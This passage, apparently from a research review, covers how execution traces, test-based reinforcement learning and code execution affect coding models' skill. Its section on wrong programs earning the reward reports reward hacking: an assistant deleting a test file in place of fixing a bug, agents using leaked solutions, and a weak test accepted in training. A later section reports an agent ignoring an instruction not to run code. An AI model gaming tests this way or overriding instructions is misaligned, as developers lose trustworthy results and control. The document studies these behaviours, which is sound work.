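| Pull requests and traces | 73.9% | 51.5% | 18.4% |
| Pull requests, traces and agent sessions | 74.5% | 54.8% | 22.1% |

Training on traces raised the model's output prediction score by 29 points but did not change its repair score. It also barely improved how well the model predicted the text of correct repairs, lowering the loss from 0.55 to 0.54. Training on agent sessions raised the repair score by 3.7 points.

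That gain is hard to interpret. It is 18 or 19 more problems out of 500, and chance can move a score on a test of this size by a couple of percentage points. The sessions also came from larger models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3-235B, so the small model may have learned good working habits from them as much as how computers respond. The team never tried agent sessions without traces, so it's unknown whether the traces made the sessions more useful.

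Training on execution traces is also less likely to help on SWE-bench, where the model works as an agent that can run the code and so has little need to predict what it would do. If knowledge of execution helps anywhere, it should help a model that has to write a function without running it.

### Using predictions to check code

Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, tested this with contest problems. They recorded the execution of about 30 million Python functions and had a model turn the traces into about 80 million descriptions in ordinary language. They fine-tuned small Qwen2.5 base models on these descriptions and standard examples of reasoning. Adding the descriptions to the fine-tuning data raised the 7-billion-parameter model's CRUXEval score from 48.5% to 75.5%, and the 3-billion-parameter model's from 37.5% to 68.0%.

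Their scores on writing code barely changed. The larger model went from 65.2% to 65.9% on HumanEval with extra tests, from 63.4% to 63.2% on a similar set of short problems, and from 41.4% to 41.3% on LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems. The smaller model's scores changed by less than a point. This agrees with Meta's larger experiment, on the kind of task where traces were more likely to help.

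The next stage was reinforcement learning on output prediction. The model read a contest solution and an input, reasoned in writing, and predicted the output, receiving a reward of 1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong. When this stage started from the Code World Model before its own reward training, accuracy on hard programs (solutions to LiveCodeBench problems) rose from 30.3% to 89.6%.

To check its own work, a model must predict what its programs do, including the faulty ones. Earlier researchers found that models fail to detect their own mistakes. Meta's released Code World Model correctly predicted the outputs of programs it had written for contest problems 57.7% of the time on one collection of problems and 68.6% on another. After the model was trained on both writing programs and predicting their outputs, the figures were 80.2% and 86.5%.

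Maimon and colleagues used this ability to choose among several attempts. Contest problems come with one to four sample tests, each with an input $x$ and the expected output $y$. From a set $S$ of candidate programs, the method picks

$$\text{Best}(S) = \arg\max_{s \in S} \sum_{(x,y)} \mathbf{1}[M(s,x) = y]$$

where $M(s,x)$ is the output that the model predicts for program $s$, and the bracket counts 1 if the prediction matches the expected output. The model thus submits the candidate that it expects to pass the most sample tests, choosing at random if several tie. No program runs. This raised the share of correct submissions by up to 5.5 points, and for the Code World Model it came close to what running the tests would have achieved.

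This helps even though the model had the sample tests when it wrote the programs, because models often submit programs that fail them. On one collection, Qwen3-32B passed the sample tests 56.3% of the time on a single attempt, but at least one of ten attempts passed on 79.0% of problems.

In another experiment, the model wrote one program, predicted its output on each sample test, and then either submitted the program or revised it, for up to ten rounds. The table compares this with a model trained only to write solutions, and with the same procedure using real outputs:

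| Method | CodeContests problems solved | LiveCodeBench problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only to write solutions | 60.8% | 61.0% |
| Revises after predicted outputs | 63.2% | 62.3% |
| Revises after real outputs | 65.3% | 63.8% |

Predicted outputs gave about half the benefit of real ones. On the CodeContests problems, 57.8% of first drafts from the model that learned to predict execution were correct, compared with 60.8% from the model that had only practised writing, perhaps because the first model had another round to revise them. Its improvement came from checking drafts rather than from writing better ones.

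This checking helps only when it is reliable. When Maimon and colleagues ran the same procedure with models that had not been trained for it, scores on the LiveCodeBench problems fell by 7.4 points for the released Code World Model and by 20.1 points for Qwen3-32B. These models often predicted the outputs wrongly or did not use their predictions.

### Seven out of nine

Wang and colleagues were more negative, concluding that execution traces are of limited use. They fine-tuned the three base models mentioned earlier on examples of faulty functions and their repairs, with a trace in one of five formats placed between the fault and the repair. They then fine-tuned the models further on writing and reasoning about code, and scored them on three tests of code writing. Training without traces had the best score in seven of the nine comparisons between models and tests.

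The count depends on which models are included as "without traces". In five of the seven cases, the best model was the base model with no fine-tuning. In the other two, it was a model fine-tuned without the repair examples. On the easy problems of LiveCodeBench, for instance, Gemma 2 solved 32.8% before fine-tuning, 6.7% after training on repairs without traces, and between 8.0% and 13.0% after training on repairs with traces. Something in the fine-tuning other than the traces made the model much worse.

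The relevant comparison is between models trained on the same repairs with and without traces. Averaged over the five trace formats, the models trained with traces do better in seven of nine comparisons, with a mean gain of about one point. The best format wins all nine, but picking it after seeing the scores overstates the benefit. Each model was trained only once and the scores are erratic, so a one-point difference is weak evidence of any effect. The data support Wang and colleagues' view that traces help little, but not the idea that leaving them out is better.

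### Rewarding each step

One method did carry over from predicting code to writing it. Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ExecVerify*, point out that a model which learns to imitate written explanations of a trace can score well by matching the wording. They turned each trace into questions with one correct answer, such as which line runs next or what value a variable has after it, and rewarded the model for its answers. The reward was

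$$R = 2\left((1-\alpha)R_{\text{out}} + \alpha R_{\text{steps}}\right)$$

where $R_{\text{out}}$ is 1 if the final output is right and 0 otherwise, $R_{\text{steps}}$ is the share of up to ten questions that the model answers correctly, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. A model with the right output and eight of ten steps right gets 1.8. With the same steps and a wrong output, it gets 0.8, where a reward for outputs alone would give nothing.

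They began with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already gone through instruction tuning. After the training on execution, every version went through reinforcement learning on tests. The table gives CRUXEval scores from before that last stage and average scores on code writing from after it:

| Training before the stage with tests | CRUXEval outputs | Code writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 53.9% |
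| Rewards for predicting whole outputs and inputs | 74.9% | 54.6% |
| Worked examples, then the same rewards | 83.5% | 54.9% |
| Worked examples, then rewards that include the steps | 85.6% | 57.1% |

Before any of this training, the model scored 51.0% on writing. Across the first three rows, output prediction again improved far more than writing, by 22.5 points compared with one. In the last row, rewarding the steps improved both about equally, adding 2.1 points to output prediction and 2.2 to writing. It also raised the model's accuracy at predicting which line runs next, on a separate test, from 51.4% to 73.0%. Following a program's path may therefore matter more for writing than predicting its final output correctly, although the evidence is a single comparison between two models.

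Improvements were also smaller on more realistic code. When the functions called external libraries, output prediction accuracy rose from 56.0% to 64.7%, less than half the gain on CRUXEval.

### Why the results differ

Put next to each other, the four studies disagree less about writing than their conclusions suggest. The figures for Wang and colleagues are averages over their three models and five trace formats:

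| Study | What the model learned from | Output prediction | Code writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CWM*, 8-billion-parameter test | Traces in 1 trillion tokens of mid-training | 44.6% to 73.9% | 18.6% to 18.4% |
| Maimon and colleagues, first stage, 7 billion | 80 million retold traces in fine-tuning | 48.5% to 75.5% | 41.4% to 41.3% |
| Wang and colleagues, 7 to 9 billion | Traces in 20 to 33 million tokens of repair examples | 56.0% to 56.2% | 38.5% to 39.5% |
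| Tang and colleagues, 7 billion | Worked examples and rewards for each step | 61.0% to 85.6% | 53.9% to 57.1% |

The amount of training data explains the differences in output prediction. Wang and colleagues used tens of millions of tokens, while Maimon and colleagues fine-tuned on 65 billion in total and Meta trained its full model on more than a trillion tokens of execution records. All of Wang and colleagues' fine-tuned models had also been trained to reason about code on separate examples, so they had less to gain from the traces.

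Wherever the model simply read traces, its results for writing code stayed flat from the smallest experiment to the largest, so scale does not explain them. A lack of knowledge about execution cannot be the main reason either, because that knowledge improved by almost 30 points without any effect on writing. A model that can trace a loop when asked does not necessarily trace it while writing one. Many faults in contest programs also come from choosing the wrong method or misreading the problem, and tracing a badly chosen method correctly does not give the model a better one.

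The gains appeared when the training or the procedure made the model use its ability to predict what code does. Tang and colleagues first trained the model to trace code, then rewarded it for writing programs that pass tests, which could reinforce any tracing habits that led to better programs. Maimon and colleagues had the model predict the output of each draft and compare it with the expected output, as a programmer would do with the actual output after running the code.

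## What rewards from running code add to next-token training

Training on execution traces greatly improved how well models predict what code does, but hardly changed how well they write it. Reinforcement learning on tests trains code writing directly by rewarding programs that pass. Developers usually add it after next-token training, so its effects show some of what training on text alone leaves out.

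### From a test result to a change in the model

One round of training has five steps:

1. The model receives a problem and samples a group of programs for it, often 8 or 16.
2. A computer runs each program against the problem's tests.
3. A fixed rule turns the results into a number, the reward.
4. The training software compares each program's reward with the average for its group.
5. It changes the model's parameters so that the tokens of better-than-average programs become more likely, and the tokens of worse ones less likely.

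The next round uses the updated model, so the model always practises on programs that it currently tends to write.

The simplest reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Other rewards give partial credit. Mishra, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Let Execution Do the Teaching*, ran twelve checks on C++ programs that clean up phone numbers. They added a point for each pass, subtracted one for each failure and divided by twelve, so a program that passed ten checks earned (10 − 2)/12, or 2/3.

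Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write the goal as making the expected reward as large as possible:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}[r]\right]$$

Here $x$ is a problem from the training set $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is a program written by the model $\pi_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$, and $r$ is its reward. A widely used method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) gives the $i$-th program in a group the score

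$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(\mathbf{r})}{\text{std}(\mathbf{r})}$$

where $\mathbf{r}$ is the list of rewards for the group. Suppose a model writes `sum_to` ten times, seven times with the correct `range(1, n + 1)` and three times with `range(1, n)`. The mean reward is 0.7 and the standard deviation 0.46, so each correct program scores 0.65 and each faulty one −1.53.

Every token gets its program's score, even if it didn't affect the result. But `total = 0` appears in all ten programs, and its ten scores add up to zero. The `+` appears only in programs that passed, and the early closing bracket only in programs that failed, so the update changes the model's behaviour where the programs differ.

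### Two kinds of training on the same token

In the corpus imagined earlier, seven in ten files continue `range(1, n` correctly. The model gives the correct `+` a probability of $q = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is an internal score. Next-token training changes $z$ by an amount proportional to $0.7 - q$. If the tests catch the faulty loop, the expected reward is $q$, and its derivative with respect to $z$ is $q(1-q)$.

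| Current probability of the correct token | Push from next-token training | Push from rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | +0.20 | +0.25 |
| 0.70 | 0 | +0.21 |
| 0.90 | −0.20 | +0.09 |
| 0.99 | −0.29 | +0.01 |

If a model writes correct code 90% of the time but the people who wrote its training corpus did so only 70% of the time, further next-token training pulls the model's accuracy back towards 70%. Rewards from running code keep pushing its accuracy up, though more weakly as failures become rare.

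Every working program also earns the same reward. The one-line formula `return n * (n + 1) // 2` earns as much as a loop that computes the same sum, whereas next-token training penalises a model for favouring the formula wherever the training file contains the loop. Training with these rewards also requires only tests, so nobody has to supply a correct program.

The drawback is that a test run provides little information. The next-token loss gives the model a target for every token, while a test run produces one number for a whole program. GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every program passes or every program fails. If each program passes with probability $p$, a group of $G$ programs contains both outcomes with probability

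$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

If each program a model writes independently has probability $p$ of passing its tests, the chance that 16 programs include both a pass and a failure is 99.7% when $p$ is 0.7, but only 1.6% when $p$ is 0.001. A model that had never read any code would almost never pass a test, so training with rewards from running code depends on the next-token training before it.

### Learning to use an error message

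*RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) combined rewards with feedback during the task. It used CodeContests, a collection of contest problems, each with public and hidden tests. The model wrote a program, and if the program failed a public test, the model received the failure as feedback and could try again, with up to three attempts in all. The reward was 1 if the final program passed every test, public and hidden, and −1 otherwise, with a small penalty for replies that were not valid code. Because the hidden tests counted, the model could not earn the reward by copying expected outputs from the feedback.

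Training started from Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 models. The table shows how often one submission, chosen from three programs, was correct on new problems. The model wrote the three programs either independently or one after another, with test results provided between attempts.

| Training | 8B, independent | 8B, with feedback | 70B, independent | 70B, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
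| Instruction tuning only | 11.6% | 10.5% | 25.9% | 27.5% |
| Rewards, one attempt per problem | 9.9% | 10.9% | 27.3% | 32.9% |
| Rewards, with feedback between attempts | 9.5% | 16.0% | 30.3% | 40.1% |

Before reward training, feedback hardly helped. The models often submitted the same program again even though the feedback showed the error. After training, they made larger changes and repaired more faults. They did much worse at repair when the researchers gave them feedback from an unrelated problem. The smaller model's whole improvement came from using feedback, since the programs it wrote without feedback got slightly worse. The larger model also got better at writing programs without feedback.

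Gehring and colleagues also tested whether ordinary next-token training could teach the same skill. They collected sessions in which the 70-billion-parameter model ended with a correct program, and trained both models to predict that text. With feedback, the larger model then scored 27.2% and the smaller one 10.0%, no better than before. The sessions contained real test results and successful repairs, but training on this record of execution was not enough here. Unlike the record, rewards also penalised failures and adjusted as the model's mistakes changed.

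Training on text from a stronger programmer can help far more. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano on 1.2 million solutions, with reasoning, from the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Its score on the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics rose from 21.7% to 46.7%. Reinforcement learning on tests then raised the score only to 48.5%. Without the fine-tuning, 30 steps of reinforcement learning raised it from 21.7% to 24.9%. The reinforcement learning was short, and strong teacher models have often had such training themselves, so some of what the student copied may have come indirectly from running code. Even so, most of the student's improvement came from next-token training on the teacher's solutions.

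The two stages can also depend on each other. *ExecCritic* (2026) trained a model to write tests that expose faults in real projects. Copying a teacher raised the model's success rate from 22.2% to 39.6%, and training with rewards then raised it to 62.2%. Without the copying stage, rewards stayed low and erratic because the model first had to learn how to explore a project and submit a valid test.

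### OpenAI's contest ratings

The best-known evidence for reward training comes from OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). It rates models in simulated contests from Codeforces, a programming competition website, using problems published after the models' training cutoff.

| System | Rating | Percentile among contestants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd |
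| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, o1 with more reward training on code | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi with a hand-designed way of choosing among many programs | 2214 | 98th |
| o3, an early version | 2724 | 99.8th |

Rewards from tests are only one of several differences between GPT-4o and o3 that could explain the rise from 808 to 2724. The later models write a long chain of thought before they answer, so they use more computation on each problem. Their reward training covered mathematics and other reasoning as well as code. OpenAI also trained o1 and o3 to run code while answering, so they could test a program before submitting it. The paper does not separate these effects.

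The step from o1 to o1-ioi is the easiest to interpret because OpenAI resumed training from o1. The extra training concentrated on hard programming problems and added 134 points, though it also included practice at running programs. Discarding programs that failed the public tests then added another 285 points, about twice as much as the extra training.

During training, o3 learned to check fast programs whose correctness is hard to judge. It often writes a second program that is slow but simple, and compares the two programs' outputs on small inputs. In the paper's example, it generates random strings of up to four letters and stops if the outputs differ. For `sum_to`, the fast program could be `n * (n + 1) // 2` and the slow one the loop. If o3 had written the loop with `range(1, n)`, the outputs would differ at n = 1, where the formula gives 1 and the loop gives 0.

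OpenAI designed a similar checking procedure by hand for o1-ioi, but writes that o3 developed this one through reinforcement learning. Human contestants also compare the outputs of fast and slow programs, so o3's training text probably described the method. Next-token training may have taught o3 the method, which rewards then trained it to use.

### A comparison with fewer differences

In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the model's size, tools and number of attempts the same at each stage. They began with Qwen3-Coder-30B, an instruction-tuned coding model, and tested it on 270 real software faults from SWE-bench Verified that they had kept out of training. Both versions trained with rewards start from the model in the second row of the table.

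| Training | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.9% | 46.7% |
| Next-token training on recorded repair sessions | 35.2% | 51.1% |
| The same, then rewards for correct repairs | 39.6% | 56.7% |
| The same, then rewards for correct repairs and for tests that catch faulty ones | 43.0% | 60.7% |

Rewarding correct repairs alone raised pass@1 by 4.4 points, or about 12 more faults fixed at the first attempt. Rewarding good tests as well nearly doubled that gain. Training also raised the number of assertions in the typical test that the model wrote for its own repair from zero to eleven. Any repair that runs without crashing passes a test with no assertions.

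Mohsin and colleagues studied all 270 faults while developing their method, so their results may be too favorable. But the gain from rewards was just as large on projects that were not in the training data.

### New ability, or the same ability used more often

Yue and colleagues argue that rewards mostly make a model better at producing answers it could already produce. They compared models before and after reward training by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models caught up, and usually did better, when both had tens or hundreds of attempts.

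The clearest figures come from mathematics, where reward training started from a true base model, Qwen2.5-7B. The training raised the model's pass@1 on new problems from 10.2% to 28.3% but lowered its pass@256 from 69.1% to 63.9%. The drop in pass@256 grew as training went on.

For code, Yue and colleagues tested Code-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with rewards on 12,000 problems, on LiveCodeBench and two sets of shorter tasks. They tested a second model, DeepCoder-14B, on LiveCodeBench alone. The curves followed the same pattern. They also list which problems each version of the smaller model could solve in one stretch of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems:

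| | Problems |
|---|---|
| Solved both before and after reward training | 19 |
| Solved only before | 4 |
| Solved only after | 1 |

Lucky guesses cannot easily explain these results, because a random program almost never passes a full set of tests. But both starting models had already been trained beyond the base-model stage. One had been instruction-tuned, and the other had learned from the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, which had itself been trained with rewards. The code results therefore show that further rewards added little breadth to models with this extra training. Only the mathematics results bear on training on text alone.

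*What Broke & Why*, a November 2026 guide to reward training, reaches the same conclusion on weaker evidence. It reports that pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3% after training, but the test had 30 problems, so the drop is a difference of one problem.

### Better programs from sampling alone

If rewards only make a model choose its likelier answers more often, it should be possible to get the same benefit without any rewards. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, did this by changing how they sampled from models. If a model gives a complete text $\mathbf{x}$ the probability $p(\mathbf{x})$, they sample it with probability proportional to

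$$p(\mathbf{x})^{\alpha}$$

with $\alpha = 4$. This favours texts that the model finds likely as a whole. Sampling at a low temperature sharpens each token separately, which can give a different result.

Suppose a model can start a function with one of two openings. The first has a probability of 40% and always leads to the same program. The second has a probability of 60% and leads to three different programs, each with an overall probability of 20%. With $\alpha = 2$, low-temperature sampling compares the squares of 0.4 and 0.6, and picks the first opening 31% of the time. Karan and Du's method compares $0.4^2$ with $3 \times 0.2^2$, and picks it 57% of the time. Under their method, a likely opening loses its advantage when its probability is split among many programs.

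Nobody can compute these probabilities for all possible programs, so the method approximates them. It generates a stretch of text, goes back to a random point, regenerates everything from there, and keeps or rejects the new version based on the probabilities the model assigns to both versions. It repeats this ten times for each stretch. The model never runs code, and its parameters stay the same.

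On HumanEval, the test of short Python functions, the base model Qwen2.5-7B gave these results:

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 32.9% |
| Low temperature | 52.4% |
| Karan and Du's sampling | 62.2% |
| Reward training on mathematics | 56.1% |

This is some of the best evidence about next-token training alone. The base model could write correct programs for many more of these problems than its ordinary samples suggested, and its own probabilities were accurate enough to find them. Most of the improvement came from lowering the sampling temperature.

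The comparison with rewards is less informative, because the last model in the table was trained with rewards on mathematics problems, not on programs checked by tests. On mathematics, it scored 74.0%, against 70.6% for Karan and Du's sampling method. The sampling method also generates about nine times as many tokens per answer, whereas reward training does most of its computation once. Sampling also cannot correct a mistake that is more probable under the model than the right answer, as a test can.

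### Problems the starting model never solved

Several later studies found gains that sampling from the starting model could not match. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) invented a programming language and puzzles based on Manufactoria, a game about building factories that sort robots. Because both were new, no model could have read solutions. A 4-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Qwen model failed every problem in one family of puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each.

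Rewarding only complete solutions taught the model nothing, as expected when every program in every group fails. Sun and colleagues therefore began by giving credit for each test passed. After about 100 steps, the model still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, but that was enough for some groups to contain a success. They then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The model barely improved for about 450 steps, then its success rate on puzzles kept out of training suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

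This refutes the general claim that rewards cannot teach a model to solve problems it could not already solve in any practical number of attempts. But the new skill was narrow, since the training puzzles came from the same family. In related experiments with programs that simulate bouncing balls, reward training helped with harder versions and new combinations of familiar problems, but much less with problems that needed a different kind of solution.

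*Beyond Inference-Time Search* (2026) tested models on writing programs that solve an optimisation problem. The best of 64 programs from the starting model fell about 28.7% short of the best known solver, while the reward-trained model fell 5.0% short. Its HumanEval score did not improve, so here too the gain was specific to the task. *KARL* (2026) trained agents to search for information rather than write code, and they did better with two attempts after training than with sixteen before it. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changed the training objective, and in most of its experiments the trained model's pass@k was higher than the starting model's even for large k.

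In Mohsin and colleagues' results, pass@8 rose by more than pass@1, which also counts against the view that rewards always reduce variety. Eight attempts are too few to settle this, since the starting models that Yue and colleagues tested often needed far more to catch up with the models trained with rewards. For Gehring and colleagues' larger model, the gain from training shrank as attempts increased. When the model could write 100 programs and submit ten, training raised its success rate only from 50.3% to 54.5%.

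Whether rewards add new ability therefore seems to depend on the training. If the model gets only pass-or-fail rewards on problems it can sometimes solve, it mainly learns to solve those problems more often. Credit for partial success, a different objective or practice over many steps can help it gain new abilities.

### Why the first attempt matters

Much of this dispute does not matter for reliability. Suppose training raises the chance that a model writes a certain function correctly from 30% to 90%. The chance that at least one of 20 attempts is correct (pass@20) was already 99.9%, so it barely changes. But the chance that the first attempt is wrong falls from 70% to 10%. If a larger program needs five such functions and their errors are independent, the chance that all five are right rises from 0.2% to 59%.

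A developer with a complete set of tests could run 256 programs and keep one that passes, so the fall in pass@256 that Yue and colleagues found would be a loss for that developer. Most people use the first program they get, so they would prefer the trained model even if it could solve no new problems.

The starting model in this example has already learned to write the correct function, but it doesn't do so consistently. This matches Yue and colleagues' results, and it means that the main weakness left by earlier training may often be in how the model selects programs, more than in its knowledge of programming. Karan and Du's results suggest that better sampling can correct part of this weakness without running code.

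### When wrong programs earn the reward

A reward from running code is only as reliable as the tests used to compute it. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes false positives, where a wrong program passes, from false negatives, where a correct one fails. Both errors do more harm in training than in evaluation, because the model learns from them.

If the only test of `sum_to` were n = 0, which the faulty loop passes, rewards would leave the model writing the bug 30% of the time. It would be worse if the person who wrote the test had made the same mistake and expected `sum_to(3)` to return 3. Rewards would then push the model towards writing the bug every time, whereas next-token training would only copy it at the rate found in the corpus.

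Developers need tests for thousands of problems, so they often generate the tests automatically. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* describes how the Qwen Team had its own models propose tests and kept those with the most agreement, which removes many random errors but not mistakes that the models share. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) describes a case from its reward training. The model had to write a test for a change to the Django web framework, and it earned the reward even though its test checked only one of the two places that mattered.

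In *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how much weak tests hurt training. They trained two copies of Qwen3-32B on the same 3,300 or so contest problems, each with a different set of tests. The original set had about 100 tests per problem, many of them similar. To build the stronger set, the researchers had a language model write almost correct programs and added tests that exposed the errors, for a total of about 200 per problem.

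| Tests used for the reward | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original tests | 65.4% | 35.6% |
| Stronger tests | 67.8% | 38.5% |
| Stronger tests and a little partial credit | 68.4% | 38.5% |

The better tests raised the LiveCodeBench score by 2.4 points, so even with 100 tests per problem, enough wrong programs had passed to limit the model's improvement. Partial credit added little. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, likewise found that rewarding the share of tests passed did not reliably improve the final model. A program that passes nine tests in ten may use a method that can never pass the tenth. Partial credit helped Sun and colleagues because they used it only at the start of training.

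A model can also pass the tests without attempting the task. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) quotes a developer who complained that an assistant had deleted a test file instead of fixing the bug. The benchmark measures this behaviour by changing tests so that they contradict the written instructions. A program that follows the instructions must then fail, so any pass counts as cheating.

Coding agents often try such shortcuts when the answer is available. *Shortcutting the Fix* (2026) measured how often agents tried to use information that revealed the solution to a software fault. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of faults in several programming languages, they did so in 58.7% to 91.0% of attempts, depending on the model. Telling the agents to solve the problem independently reduced this to between 9.4% and 14.2%. The tests used finished models, so they do not show that reward training caused the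 behaviour. But if such a shortcut succeeds during training, the reward makes the model more likely to use it again.

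## Running code while writing it, compared with reasoning about it unrun

Training with rewards adjusts a model's parameters using the results of past runs. A coding agent can also run its draft and learn from the result as it works. Some programmers think being able to run code matters more than anything in the training, because a run can expose a model's mistaken assumption about Python within seconds.

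In *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) responds to developers who lost confidence in language models after one invented a method or library. He argues that such inventions do little harm because the program stops with an error as soon as anyone runs it, whereas a false statement in an essay triggers no error. The developer can then fix the code or paste the error back to the model, and a coding agent does this by itself. Invented package names are a partial exception, since an attacker may have registered one.

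Willison worries more about mistakes that compilers and interpreters don't detect, which he says happen all the time. He advises developers not to trust code until they have seen it work.

### From an error message to a repair

Suppose an agent has to write a function that returns the median of a list, which is the middle value once the list is in order. It begins with this draft:

```python
def median(values):
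    values = values.sorted()
    return values[len(values) // 2]
```

Python lists have no method called `sorted`. The agent calls the function, reads the result, changes the first line of the body and tries again:

| First line of the body | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `values = values.sorted()` | `median([5, 1, 3])` | Error: a list has no attribute `sorted` |
| `values = values.sort()` | `median([5, 1, 3])` | Error: an object of type `NoneType` has no length |
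| `values = sorted(values)` | `median([5, 1, 3])` | 3 |
| `values = sorted(values)` | `median([1, 2, 3, 4])` | 3 |

The first two runs each expose one of the agent's two false beliefs about Python. The first error message names the invented method, and recent versions of Python suggest `sort` instead. Following that suggestion causes the second error, because `sort` rearranges the list and returns nothing. The built-in function `sorted` returns a new list, so the third call gives the right answer.

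The result in the last row is also wrong, since the median of 1, 2, 3 and 4 is 2.5. Python raises no error, and an agent that stops after the third call misses the problem. Even an agent that makes the fourth call can recognize the result as wrong only if it has the correct answer to compare it with.

These corrections last only as long as the session. The software engineer Dan Luu has repeatedly watched OpenAI's Codex call Rust's build tool with the wrong arguments, read the error and immediately fix the call. On his projects, this takes noticeable time unless he tells the agent beforehand how to make the call.

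### Repairing a program or writing another

In 2023 Xinyun Chen and colleagues at Google published an early study of such cycles, *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*. Their models ran a program, explained it in words and revised it. This raised accuracy by up to 12 percentage points on tasks with tests. The gain was 2 to 3 points on database queries without tests, where the models relied mostly on their own explanations.

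Theo Olausson and colleagues made a harder comparison the same year in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* A repair costs computation that could have gone into a fresh program, so they gave both approaches the same budget. Suppose a model can write two programs for a problem, and tests will pick out one that works. If a fresh program works with probability $p$ and a repair of a failed one works with probability $r$, the chances of success are

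$$p + (1-p)\,p \quad \text{with two fresh programs}, \qquad p + (1-p)\,r \quad \text{with a repair}$$

Repair is therefore better only if $r$ is larger than $p$. If $p$ is 40%, at least one of two fresh programs succeeds 64% of the time. Writing one program and repairing it if it fails succeeds 58% of the time if $r$ is 30%, and 73% if $r$ is 55%. Repair can easily be the worse choice when the first program used the wrong method, because the model keeps patching a program it should discard.

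Olausson and colleagues found that having GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Code Llama repair their own failed programs brought modest gains on some sets of problems and none on others, after accounting for the extra computation. They attributed this to the models' poor explanations of what had gone wrong. Repairs improved when a stronger model wrote the explanation, and when human programmers explained the faults to GPT-4, its share of successful repairs rose from about a third to about a half. The test results were the same in each case, so the improvement came from better diagnosis rather than more access to execution.

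Gehring and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models hardly benefited from test results until they had learned to use them through reinforcement learning. This suggests that access to execution is not enough without training in how to use the results.

### Agents that may not run the project

By 2025 coding agents routinely ran code. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, counted an average of 8.8 test runs per task in 7,745 public records of agents working on SWE-bench. They then had three agents try to fix the same 200 bugs with and without permission to run code. Without permission, the agents were told not to run tests or project scripts, and their machines lacked the software the projects depend on. They could still read and search every file and try out single lines of plain Python.

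Half of the bugs came from SWE-bench Verified and half from SWE-bench Lite, another selection from the same collection. The table gives the share that each agent fixed:

| Agent and model | Bugs | Without running code | With running code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Lite | 63% | 64% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verified | 64% | 67% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | Lite | 74% | 73% |
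| Codex, GPT-5.2 | Verified | 73% | 75% |
| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Lite | 7% | 6% |
| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Verified | 13% | 14% |

For the two commercial agents, running code added 1.25 points on average. In 21 of their 400 pairs of attempts, only the attempt with execution succeeded, and in 16 only the attempt without it. This difference could easily be due to chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a real benefit of about four points. The gap was that large in the strictest version of the experiment, in which Lin and colleagues blocked Claude Code's test commands because it had sometimes ignored the instruction not to run code. It then fixed 63 of the 100 Verified bugs, compared with 67 when it could run code. On contest problems, Maimon and colleagues' model had a similar advantage with real outputs, scoring about three to five points higher than a model trained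 only to write solutions.

Without running code, Claude Code used 56% to 62% fewer tokens and finished in about half the time, although Codex saved little.

The agents gained so little partly because they could find the fault by reading. On bugs that the commercial agents fixed both with and without running code, they chose a correct file to edit more than 95% of the time in either case. The agents' own tests were also too lenient. Among the failed repairs that the agents had tested themselves, Claude Code's tests passed at least once in 81% of cases, and Codex's in all of them.

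The weaker model in OpenCode could do worse with more test runs. It fixed the most bugs, 14% and 17%, when its instructions allowed a single test run. With unlimited runs, test output took up much of its context window, and it more often failed to produce any patch.

None of this tests a model trained on text alone. Anthropic and OpenAI train coding models with rewards from running code, so the models behind the two commercial agents had probably learned a lot from code run during training. The bugs also come from well-known Python projects, whose fixes have been public for years. Lin and colleagues found that an agent's two patches for the same bug were identical in only 24% of cases for Claude Code and 1% for Codex. The agents were therefore probably not mainly reproducing fixes word for word, but a model might still have memorized which function was at fault.

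Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, tried a milder restriction on all 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. They told two agents not to write new test files, but still let them run the projects' existing tests and short commands. Kimi K2 Thinking solved 304 problems, down from 317, and DeepSeek V3.2 solved 291, down from 300. Neither drop is statistically significant, though the data are compatible with a true loss of about six percentage points for each model. They also told GPT-5.2, which rarely writes test files, to write them. It solved 359 problems with or without this instruction, gaining 27 problems and losing 27 others when told to write tests.

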